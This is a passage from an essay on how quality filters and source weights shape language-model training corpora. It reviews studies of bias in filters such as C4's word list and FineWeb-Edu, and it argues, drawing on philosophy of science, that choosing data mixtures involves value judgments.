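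The role of wealth is the least certain of these findings. In the appendix, Gururangan and colleagues add the racial make-up of each school to the regression, and home values are no longer significant. When they instead add the Republican share of the 2016 vote, neither home values nor the rural share is significant. These features are so closely correlated in the United States that a regression can hardly separate their effects. The regression also leaves out the articles' topics, so some of the gap may arise because students in some places write more about national politics while students elsewhere write more about school events such as the holiday dance.

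The schools are not a random sample either, since they all used the same website template. The scores show which articles the filter would favour, but they don't measure how much rural or urban writing ended up in GPT-3's training data.

### Other standards of quality

A developer might accept a filter that favours writing from educated cities if it also selected writing that was good in some other sense. Gururangan and colleagues tested the filter against three such standards.

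The first was factual reliability. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085). If the test covered all of these articles, that p-value suggests any difference is too small to be useful, because the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed the filter would differ by only about two percentage points at any cut-off.

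Next they scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which drew out personal experiences, scored slightly below the baseline.

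The last test used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The filter scored prize-winning poetry and plays below prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even below fan fiction. This is expected from a filter that counts words and word pairs, since poems and plays don't look much like encyclopedia articles or news.

Gururangan and colleagues don't treat examiners or prize juries as neutral judges, and point out that 84 percent of Pulitzer winners have been white and 84 percent male. They explain all these results by arguing that every filter carries a language ideology, a term from sociolinguistics for the common, often unspoken beliefs people use to justify how language is used in society. One such belief is that an edited news report is better English than a personal story. They conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and that the right choice of text depends on what the model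 is for.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of writing than school newspapers, and more filters than GPT-3's. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about me" or "about us" page, extracted what the owners said about their work, interests and location, and paired each page with a random page from the same site. They then ran ten filters on the random pages: five classifiers or similar models that score quality, one set of rules, and four programs that identify English.

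For the scoring filters, they simulated keeping only the top tenth of pages and, at the other extreme, removing only the bottom tenth. If scores were unrelated to subject, each subject would keep 10 percent of its pages in the first case and lose 10 percent in the second. The table shows the subjects furthest from these rates.

| Reference text | Subject kept most often | Subject removed most often |
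|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
| Wikipedia, scored by how predictable the page is | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

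The last two filters share their reference text, but their rankings of subjects correlated at only 0.38, so the scoring method matters as well as the reference text. Both kept legal pages at well above the average rate (18 percent for the first of the two). The three filters that used pages linked from Reddit or cited by Wikipedia removed 16 to 21 percent of blogs.

The results by occupation were similar to those by subject. The GPT-3-style filter kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages in the first simulation and removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages in the second. All five quality models gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

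Some of Lucy and colleagues' findings did not suggest that filters favor the privileged. Nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages, even on the same subject, apparently because company pages are shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected organizations to do better because they have editors and marketing staff. They also found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product. In a regression that included subject, region, page length and type of owner, subject often had the strongest effect on quality scores.

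Geography mattered more for the programs that identify English. The one used for The Pile was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but full of product names and foreign place names, which the programs misread. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

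### A list of forbidden words

Some filters remove documents using a word list instead of a score. C4, the web corpus on which Google trained its T5 model, leaves out every document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this step. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, and the list removed 21 percent of the tokens but about 8 percent of the documents (30 million of 395 million).

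"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" examined documents that a blocklist of words had removed from the C4 dataset. When 100,000 of them were grouped by vocabulary, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample read by hand, 22 percent of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were judged inoffensive or non-sexual. The list therefore worked as intended in most of these cases, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

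Dodge and colleagues also sorted the corpus by dialect, using a classifier trained on tweets and census data. The list removed 42 percent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check texts from C4 that the classifier behind those dialect figures had picked out. The speakers found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23 percent of those where the classifier's confidence was above 90 percent. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42 percent figure therefore covers many documents that were not written in the dialect. However, a second tool, which detects grammatical features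 such as "he be driving", supports the direction of the finding, since every feature it looked for was less frequent after the word list was applied.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure may be lower for flagged text in general.

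### Scores for educational value

Since 2024 many developers have defined quality with written instructions instead of reference text. For FineWeb-Edu, the best-known example, a large language model followed written criteria to rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. Developers typically discard pages that score below 3. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using a language model to rate 100,000 pages in this way for an Arabic model, and *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar method for a German one.

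This is an improvement in one respect, since anyone can read the criteria and disagree with them. But the scores still depend on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect was larger for two similar filters from Nvidia. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 percent of the pages rose from a score of 2 or less to at least 3, the cut-off. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas, and science was among the highest-scoring both before and after rewriting.

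Some of the increase may be justified, since a clear, orderly page is arguably more educational than a rambling one with the same facts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three people rate each of 100 documents using the same written criteria as the language model, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. They had picked documents whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for other documents.

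The old pattern shows most clearly in dialect. Deas and colleagues measured African American English in 12 corpora, using the imperfect classifier described above. It accounted for about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb, the general web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth as much. RedPajama-v2, the most lightly filtered corpus, had the highest share, at 0.18 percent. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American English, especially among song lyrics and social media posts. None of these newer studies repeats the school newspaper test, so it remains unknown whether educational-value filters also favour writers from cities and educated areas.

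### English standards in a hundred languages

Most languages lack the rated examples needed to train a filter. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) address this in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They machine-translated about five million web documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. The resulting filter applies criteria written for English pages to text in more than 100 languages.

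The adapted FineWeb-Edu filter might discard local knowledge. Sabolčec and colleagues tested for this with an 8-billion-parameter model and a benchmark of questions about different cultures. With the adapted filter, the model answered 61.6 percent correctly, compared with 61.4 percent with a filter trained on examples in the languages themselves. When they trained the adapted filter on English text alone, the score fell to 59.3 percent. They conclude that the adaptation adds no cultural bias, provided that the English filter and the underlying language representations are unbiased. The studies of English filters give reason to doubt that condition. The benchmark also tests what a model knows about a country, which the model could learn from foreigners' accounts even if the filter discarded what local people wrote.

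Other multilingual results are mixed. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that a model trained on data selected by one Arabic filter performed worse than a model trained on unfiltered data, possibly because the filter's reference examples did not represent educational quality in Arabic well.

### What higher test scores justify

Developers have a good reply to much of this criticism. Gururangan and colleagues accept that much of the web is repeated boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech, and that some selection is unavoidable. The developers of the German model trained one version on text their pipeline had rejected, and it did worst on German tests. Filtering can also help after the obvious rubbish is gone. Wettig and colleagues started with a corpus that had already been cleaned by rules and stripped of duplicates.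 Adding the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score on their nine tests from 51.6 to 54.2 percent, and the DCLM filter raised it to 55.1.

This rebuts the view that developers should simply stop filtering, but it does not show that they had to discard the particular pages they did. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the score on a set of easy science questions by almost ten points but lowered scores on three of the nine tests, those covering common sense, everyday physical reasoning and social situations. The DCLM filter lowered only one score, by less than a point. Deas and colleagues note that the benchmarks used in filtering decisions draw on material such as academic exams and video captions, where African American English is rare. A filter could probably remove nearly all text in the dialect without lowering the average score.

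*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that such filters raise test scores by removing the worst text, not because the text they keep resembles the reference examples. One filter in the study had learned to rate short texts as higher quality because of a quirk in its reference examples. If the paper is right about why these filters work, higher test scores are good evidence for discarding junk but weaker evidence for ranking one acceptable page above another. A developer who keeps only the top tenth of the web relies heavily on such rankings.

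Including more writing is not always better. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather not have their work in a training corpus. Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to imitate and might reinforce harmful stereotypes. Relaxing the filter would bring in more of these texts too.

Developers can, however, keep a filter's benefits without accepting the mix of text it produces. Wettig and colleagues first fixed how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, and used the FineWeb-Edu filter only to choose the best pages within each one. The average score rose from 54.2 to 56.2 percent, and the common-sense score, which the filter had lowered, rose above its original level. A developer could in principle set shares for regions or dialects the same way, but would need a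 more reliable dialect classifier than the one used on C4.

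## What would make such a choice a value judgment?

A developer who reserved part of a corpus for rural writers or a dialect would clearly be acting on a view about fairness. The Pile gave Stack Exchange more passes than court opinions, and it is less obvious that this choice reflected any such view. People who disagree about cases like this often use "value judgment" in different senses, and in some of those senses almost every choice qualifies.

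### Four senses of the claim

*Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) separates the senses in which a choice can involve values, using a scheme that the philosopher Zina Ward proposed in 2021 for the choices scientists make. In machine learning, the engineers make the choices, not the program. Under Ward's scheme, values may help cause a choice, or they may be goods that the choice affects, the chooser's motives, or reasons that would justify the choice.

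Suppose a developer raises forum text from 6 to 10 percent of the training tokens and cuts court opinions from 6 to 2 percent to make room. Values certainly helped cause this choice, since she would have had no data proportions to set if her company hadn't wanted a language model, perhaps for profit or prestige. But that wish also helped cause every other decision in the project, including which brand of hard disk to use. As Ward points out, once values influence the decision to take up a research project, they are causally upstream of everything in it.

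The change also affects things people value. A tenant who asks the finished model about an eviction may get a friendlier answer, or a less reliable one. But keeping the old weights would have affected the tenant too. Ward calls it "basically tautological" that a choice affects goods in the world when getting it wrong has practical consequences. Sterkenburg finds both causal claims just as trivial for machine learning. It matters how large the effects are and who feels them, but those are questions for experiments.

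Motives vary more. The developer may want a chattier model because it would sell more subscriptions, or she may think that ordinary people's writing deserves more room than judges' writing. Both motives reflect non-epistemic values, the term philosophers use for moral, political, social and commercial considerations. Or she may have used more forum text because small trial models made more accurate predictions with it. Accuracy is an epistemic value, which means it is valued because it leads towards truth. Outsiders can rarely establish the motive, and sometimes there was none. If nobody considered why court opinions should get fewer passes in The Pile, no value motivated that choice.

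Someone could still ask the compilers to defend their choice. Ward's example is a politician who owns a nursing home company and votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly. His motive is money, but his public reason, that healthcare is unequal and deficient, might still justify the vote. Similarly, a developer with a purely commercial motive might have chosen a data mixture that is easy to defend on other grounds.

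The dispute over training data is about this last sense. If epistemic considerations could settle how much weight to give forum text, a developer could defend that weight without any view about what is good, important or fair, whatever her motives were. Otherwise, any defence of the weight requires such a view, even if nobody thought about the weight when setting it.

### The value-free ideal

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether epistemic considerations are enough. Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that no scientist can work from "just the facts", the way scientists are popularly pictured. A general conclusion always goes beyond the observations behind it, and any finite set of observations fits many incompatible theories, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The same problem arises when a language model trained on a finite corpus has to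 assign probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet written, because the corpus alone doesn't determine those probabilities. Going beyond the data in either case requires assumptions, which Johnson calls canons of inference.

In 1977 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed some values that he thought scientists could share: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The list became a benchmark for which assumptions the value-free ideal permits, although the ideal is older. The ideal allows scientists to rely on epistemic values like these when drawing conclusions from evidence, but forbids them to rely on moral, political or social ones. For example, a researcher who hopes that a drug works must not treat that hope as a reason to believe that it does.

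The value-free ideal applies only to scientific inference. Neither side denies that values may guide which research projects scientists take up. Heather Douglas, one of the ideal's best-known critics, suggested a more accurate name, the "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal".

### The cost of being wrong

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument against the ideal in 1953. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, ethically as well as practically. Johnson adapts one of Rudner's examples, in which engineers should demand more confidence in a seat belt buckle than in a trouser belt buckle. The chance of error in such conclusions is called inductive risk. Douglas revived the argument in 2000, and later stressed that scientists have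 a duty not to be reckless or negligent in what they assert, because the public treats them as authorities.

The argument applies readily to filtering. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability *p* that a page is junk. Let *a* be the harm of keeping a junk page and *b* the harm of discarding a good one. Discarding the page does less expected harm than keeping it when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, that is, when

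*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should discard pages with a *p* above 0.5. If losing a good page is four times as bad as keeping a junk one, the cut-off is 0.8. The classifier supplies *p*, but data about the pages can't supply *a* and *b*. If a developer measures both in benchmark points, the benchmark determines whose losses count, even though the calculation looks purely technical. The word list used to filter C4 kept out pornography but also some writing about same-sex marriage, and few benchmarks would measure that loss to the people who wrote it.

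Source weights raise the same problem. A developer might wrongly conclude from small trial runs that cutting court opinions does no harm, and people who rely on the model for legal information would then be worse off. If she wrongly keeps them, the model may be slightly worse at everything else. How much evidence she should require before cutting them depends on how bad each error would be compared with the other.

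The standard reply to Rudner, usually credited to Richard Jeffrey (1956), is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Defenders of the ideal respond that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so it carries no risk. Johnson does not settle this dispute but points out that most machine learning programs in use go on to classify and decide.

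A base model looks much like Jeffrey's scientist, since it only produces probabilities for the next token. But its developers can't use Jeffrey's reply, because they have to train on a particular mixture, and other people can't weigh a mixture for themselves as they could an estimate. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by publishing code that lets anyone rebuild The Pile without components they object to. That helps people who train models, but someone who downloads a finished model can't change what it was trained on.

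### Drawing the line between kinds of value

Helen Longino objects that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from other values. She compared Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist philosophy of science, which includes novelty, applicability to human needs, and "ontological heterogeneity", a readiness to recognize many different kinds of thing. Kuhn's consistency favours theories that fit what scientists already accept, while novelty favours theories that break with it. Where accepted theories have ignored women, preferring consistency helps keep women ignored. Longino concludes that preferring either virtue in such a setting is partly political.

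Johnson finds two arguments here. The first is that if a scientist needs a social or political reason to put consistency before novelty, the choice is not purely epistemic, however respectable consistency is. The second is that an epistemic virtue can absorb the values of the society in which people apply it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 after trials that ignored average metabolic differences between men and women. It was simpler to treat all patients as one kind, with men as the standard. About twenty years later, research showed that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning.

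A defender of the ideal can answer that the trials were just bad science. The assumption that one dose suits everyone was false, and researchers could have discovered that without any political premise. I think this answer is fair for the drug, because how quickly women's bodies clear it is a matter of fact. The answer is much weaker for a quality filter. A filter that measures resemblance to Wikipedia also applies one standard to everyone, and Gururangan and colleagues found that such a filter gives lower scores to rural school newspapers. But researchers can't measure what score a school newspaper should get, so better science alone can't establish that the lower scores are a mistake, let alone correct them.

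### From science to machine learning

Johnson extends these arguments to machine learning. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of all self-interest, could design a value-free algorithm. The engineer would still have to choose a type of model and a loss function, and the data would not determine either choice. To defend those choices, the engineer would have to appeal to the program's purpose, which depends on social and political facts. Johnson concludes that the kinds of algorithms people use cannot be value-free, even in principle.

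Sterkenburg objects to this argument because an assumption used to draw a conclusion from data need not be a value. A chemist who finds that a sample of some salt has a certain crystal form might conclude that all samples of it do. She relies on a belief about crystals, that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Similarly, the designers of an early neural network for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and others described in 1989, built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in other parts. This is a belief about images, and they adopted it for the sake of accuracy.

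One could object that such beliefs rest on earlier inductions, and that David Hume showed that induction has no ultimate justification. Sterkenburg replies that moral and political values can't provide that justification either, because if they could, they would solve Hume's problem. The lack of an ultimate epistemic justification therefore doesn't show that these beliefs rest on other values instead.

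Sterkenburg nevertheless accepts much of Johnson's conclusion because of what engineers do in practice. The digit reader's designers could not train it to minimize the number of errors, because the method needs a smooth function, so they minimized the mean squared error instead. Accuracy did not require that choice, or their choice of starting values for the network. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this sort of convenience belongs with ethical and social values. He also doesn't assess the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest.

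His picture fits data mixing well. A developer can cap the number of passes over a text solely because they believe that repeated passes bring diminishing returns, which is a belief about training. Johnson's picture fits better when a developer has to explain why a gain in predicting forum posts makes up for a loss in predicting court opinions.

### Is a corpus more like a question or like evidence?

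Neither philosopher focuses on corpora. Johnson sets data aside because social patterns so obviously shape it, and Sterkenburg analyzes only the learning algorithm. This leaves defenders of the value-free ideal with a promising reply. The ideal has always allowed values to influence the choice of a question, and choosing a corpus might be a way of choosing a question. On this view, values play no further role once the developers have decided what kind of text to model, because the model then predicts that text either well or badly.

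Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples succeeds, lends this some support. In its standard setting, the training examples come from an unknown distribution *D*, and the aim is to make as few errors as possible on further examples from *D*. The digit reader learned from zip codes on mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Handwritten mail existed before anyone trained anything, so a sample could misrepresent it, and the designers did report errors on writing styles missing from their training set. Developers of a language model, by contrast, construct their own distribution:

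*D* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + …,

where *D*₁ is the distribution of text in the first source and *w*₁ is its weight. Raising forums from 6 to 10 percent does not give the model a less faithful sample of *D*. It gives the model a different *D* to learn. In this respect a weight is no more true or false than a biologist's decision to study beetles.

But people usually ask an assistant about facts, such as whether a landlord can evict them without notice, rather than which words are likely in a mixture. The correct answer doesn't depend on *D*. For such questions, the texts in the corpus serve as testimony. If forum posters often repeat a legal myth that court opinions contradict, adding forum text adds testimony for the myth, and training doesn't separately check which source is right.

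A historian who writes about tenants' memories of housing court may leave out the rulings, because that is a choice of subject. But if the historian claims to explain what the law required, leaving them out withholds evidence. Developers of a general-purpose model do both things at once, because the same model will be used to imitate how tenants talk and to explain the law to them. The historian's readers can also see what the book is about, while someone who asks a chatbot about an eviction isn't shown what mixture of training data the model learned from.

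Developers who tune weights to a benchmark, by contrast, are asking which mixture will score best, and the trial runs are their evidence. The value-free ideal applies directly to this question. A developer who reported a win for a forum-heavy mixture just because she liked forums would be cheating. Values enter when developers choose the benchmark. But developers don't always keep that choice separate from the search for the best mixture. If the winning mixture contained too much adult content, most would change the target or add a restriction. Sterkenburg likewise doubts that engineers can cleanly separate formulating a learning problem from solving it.

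So if a corpus is like a question, values do enter into the choice of corpus, but they are allowed to. If it is like evidence, more of the decisions can be purely epistemic. Removing text that an extraction program has garbled, for example, improves the evidence on almost any subject and needs no view about fairness. The balance between forums and court opinions is harder to settle this way, because forums show what people ask and how they talk, while court opinions show how judges apply the law. A developer who has to trade one against the other needs a view about which matters more.

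### What The Pile's compilers left out

Gao and colleagues published a list of datasets they considered for The Pile but rejected. They turned some down because they were too small or because the English part did not merit inclusion by itself. They explained three other exclusions individually, giving quite different kinds of reasons.

The clearest moral case is the exclusion from The Pile of the US Congressional Record, the official record of debate in Congress since 1800. Gao and colleagues found a large quantity of "extremely racist content" in it, which they did not think appropriate for a general-purpose dataset. They wrote that the Record reflects the biases of the political class over two centuries, including support for segregation. Their motive and their justification were both openly non-epistemic. If anything, accuracy was a reason to include the Record, since it is authoritative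 evidence of what politicians said. They did not object to parliamentary debate as such, because The Pile includes the proceedings of the European Parliament from 1996 to 2012.

The exclusion is in tension with their general policy of documenting troubling content rather than removing it. They argued that cleaning up training data is the wrong way to stop models from producing hateful text. A person can read something racist without adopting its views, and they hoped the same would be true of future models. Because it was not yet true, they made what they called "editorial decisions". The decision on the Record has the structure Rudner described, because they were unsure what a model would learn from it and judged one mistake to be worse than the other.

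Gao and colleagues left fan fiction out of The Pile because other sources were easier to obtain, though they described it as a significant untapped resource, with hundreds of gibibytes online in a short form that most training corpora lack. To defend this choice, they would have to say that their time was better spent elsewhere. That is a judgment about importance, but a modest one that hardly anybody would dispute on moral grounds. The omission may still have changed the corpus a great deal, since The Pile's largest source, its sample of Common Crawl, was only 227 gibibytes. How much a decision affects a corpus therefore doesn't determine how morally loaded its justification is.

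The third case mixes moral and practical reasons. The compilers had already downloaded and processed stories from Literotica, an erotic fiction site, before deciding not to use them. The stories contained stereotypes, including racial fetishes, and needed more scrutiny than the team had given other sources. The compilers had also left out fan fiction for convenience, which strengthened the case for excluding the Literotica stories, because they would have been the only short fiction in The Pile and might have skewed the models trained on it.

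Other developers can weigh official records differently. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI released in 2025, includes transcripts of congressional hearings and Hansard, the official record of the United Kingdom's legislatures. The stated reason for including government and legal texts is that they expose models to formal argument, legal reasoning and procedural language. This is not a direct reversal, because hearings differ from the floor debates in the Congressional Record, but the emphasis has moved from what such texts express to what a model can learn from them.

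### Which values are legitimate?

Calling the exclusion of the Congressional Record a value judgment doesn't imply that it was wrong. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* takes it as settled that machine learning involves non-epistemic values and addresses how to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. This distinction differs from the one Longino disputed, since a moral value can be a legitimate influence.

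According to the paper, two approaches dominate. Some people name particular values, such as fairness or transparency, that should guide the work. Others, especially engineers, accept any value as long as the system performs well. Philosophers of science have suggested further tests. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a claim needs, but not to replace the evidence. Elizabeth Anderson objects to values that drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. By Anderson's test, a developer may give forum text more weight so that a model can interpret slang, but not so that its answers favor the political party most forum users support.

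*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes that any such test should lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose, an idea it takes from Wendy Parker's work on scientific models. An adequate system has to suit its users and circumstances as well as represent its subject accurately. By this standard, leaving out the Congressional Record would ruin a tool for historians of Congress but do little harm to a spelling tutor. Gao and colleagues also observed that what counts as appropriate data can vary wildly with the application. But they were building a corpus for general-purpose models, and no one can judge whether such a corpus is adequate for its purpose until someone decides which of its many uses matter most.

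## Could any way of setting the weights be neutral?

Developers would not need to decide which uses of a general-purpose model matter most if they had a neutral way of setting the source weights. Whether one exists depends on what "neutral" means. According to *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), a system is neutral only if no value outside its aim affects how it delivers its results. A tour guide's aim, for example, is to show tourists the local attractions, so a guide who takes them to shops that pay her a commission isn't neutral. Some photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. They aren't neutral either, because protecting the currency isn't part of the aim of copying, though few people would object to this.

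Phillips-Brown uses "aim" to mean what a thing is for, whatever its owner hopes to gain from it. The owner of a search engine may want profit, but the engine's aim is to give relevant results. He argues that no search engine can be neutral in pursuing this aim, even if its owner has no stake in the ranking, because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and adds something about an obscure hurricane and about forest fires. Another briefly discusses Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, but the second covers a better-known storm and a type of disaster more similar to hurricanes. To rank one above the other, somebody has to weigh these qualities against each other, and relevance doesn't determine the weights, so they have to come from some other value.

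Phillips-Brown notes that the argument has limits. Pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's home page is. If an operator ranked the philosopher's page first for money, an outside value would override relevance. Operators can avoid this, but when relevance doesn't settle the order, they have to supplement it with outside values.

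Phillips-Brown does not discuss training corpora, but his argument seems to extend to them easily, because text quality also has several dimensions. A court opinion may be accurate and closely reasoned, while a forum thread shows how worried tenants ask for help. Which is better training text overall depends on how much each merit counts, and the word "quality" does not settle that.

### Two mixtures compared

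Suppose a developer has trained trial models on two data mixtures and tested them on legal questions and everyday dialogue.

| Mixture | Legal questions | Everyday dialogue | Average, equal importance | Average, 70% on law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| B | 60 | 64 | 62 | 61.2 |

B wins if the two abilities get equal weight, and A wins if law gets 70 percent. The order changes when law's weight reaches 7/12, about 58 percent. Further trial runs could not show whether law should get more or less than that.

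Giving the tests equal importance is not neutral, because the result depends on how they are marked. If stricter marking halved both dialogue scores, to 25 and 32, A would have the higher equal-importance average, 47.5 to 46, although neither model had changed.

Some comparisons need no such judgment. A third mixture that scored 58 on law and 49 on dialogue would be worse than both A and B however anyone weighed the tests. Phillips-Brown also acknowledges that some philosophers deny that having several dimensions makes options incomparable, and he claims only that it sometimes does. If those philosophers are right, either A or B may be better overall. The developer would still have to find out which, and anyone who told her would be judging how important law and conversation are.

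### Taking the web as it comes

A developer could decline to judge and let each kind of text keep its natural share. This rule is appealing because nobody at the company needs a view about law or gossip. The shares come from what millions of people chose to write, and outsiders can check whether the corpus matches them.

Keeping the natural shares gives poor results on the usual tests. In *Olmix*'s experiments with billion-parameter models, the best mixture found by reusing earlier ratios scored 12 percent better than the natural shares and matched their final performance in about a third of the training steps. The tests covered mathematics, code and common sense, and a defender of natural shares can fairly reply that the rule was meant to avoid choosing tests. But developers who follow it still get models that are weaker in those abilities.

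More basically, the web has no single set of natural shares. Someone first has to decide whether copied pages count once or every time, and whether spam counts at all. When *Olmix* compares mixtures of web topics, its "natural distribution" is that of DCLM, a corpus already filtered for quality. So a baseline that is natural relative to one stage of the work can be heavily selected relative to an earlier one.

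Outside the web crawl, the size of a source often reflects publishing practices. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, and they are quite unlike ordinary prose in wording and repetitiveness. This is partly why EleutherAI rejected weights proportional to size. Hardly anyone would defend giving patents so much of a model's training just because patent offices produce a lot of text.

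Natural shares also favour people who publish a lot. An example from Phillips-Brown helps to show why others might object. He imagines a search operator with no political preferences who gives heavy weight to how well known a subject is, so a small party that struggles for attention appears low in the results. The party has grounds for complaint because the operator could just as well have given fame less weight. It would have no such grounds if its pages were less relevant on every weighting. People who write little online are in the small party's position when developers adopt natural shares.

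### Representing people or speech in proportion

Developers could instead make a corpus represent the population, as a good opinion poll does, but they would still have to decide what to count. This approach would correct the web's bias towards prolific writers, and it rests on the attractive principle that everyone counts equally.

Phillips-Brown makes a similar point about random choice, which people often regard as neutral. In his example, a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, so it can't be neutral both among the candidates and between the parties. If it draws a name from all six, each candidate has the same chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it picks a party at random and then a candidate from that party, the parties have the same chance, but each Democrat has a one-in-four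 chance and each Republican one in eight.

Proportional weights lead to the same conflict, because weights can be proportional to text or to people, and either choice is unequal by the other measure. If 90 people in a community each write one page a year and the other ten each write a hundred, those ten get 92 percent of the weight in a corpus proportional to text, but 10 percent in one proportional to people.

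Court opinions make the choice of unit harder still. Very few people are judges, so counting writers would remove almost all legal text. If an opinion represents the people whose disputes it governs, legal text might deserve a large share. Census data doesn't determine which of these is the right way to represent a society in writing. Population shares are also hard to reach for a large group with little published writing, because developers would have to repeat its documents in training more often than they usually allow.

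How developers divide a corpus into categories also affects results. *Topic Over Source* (2025) reports that adjusting weights by topic consistently produced better models than adjusting them by source, apparently because a single source contains both useful and less useful topics. The comparison was based on test scores, not fair representation.

Finer categories do not remove the problem. *LinMix* divides the same web corpus into 24 topics, and also into 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats. It keeps only the larger half of these combinations, which covers 94 percent of the corpus, because nearly empty categories add noise to the estimates. That is statistically sensible, but a developer who wanted every kind of writer represented might care most about the other 6 percent.

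### Letting an optimizer choose

An optimizer uses small trial models to search for the best-scoring mixture, so it doesn't depend on anybody's taste in prose. Other people can rerun the search and check the answer, which they can't do with a developer's feeling that academic papers are better than forums. This is an advantage over setting weights by hand, even if the results aren't always better. When EleutherAI tried an automatic method on the Common Pile, the resulting weights did not improve on those set by rules of thumb.

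But the optimizer needs a target. *Olmix* lists seven choices that anyone designing a mixing method has to make, including the size of the trial models, the number of runs and the type of regression, but the list leaves out which tests to use and how much each should count. The method takes its 52 equally weighted tests as given. *LinMix* optimizes separately for three targets: science questions, common-sense reasoning, and common-sense reasoning plus a test of everyday physical knowledge. Nothing in the mathematics favours any one of the three, and Wettig and colleagues found that two popular benchmarks "call for remarkably different data mixtures".

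In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare benchmarks with IQ tests and argue that benchmarks themselves can't be neutral. They treat intelligence as a thick concept, a philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy" or "open-minded". A benchmark score likewise describes what a model did and ranks the model as better or worse than others. Since nobody can test every task, a benchmark's designers have to decide which abilities they want to encourage, and that depends on what kinds of system they think are worth building.

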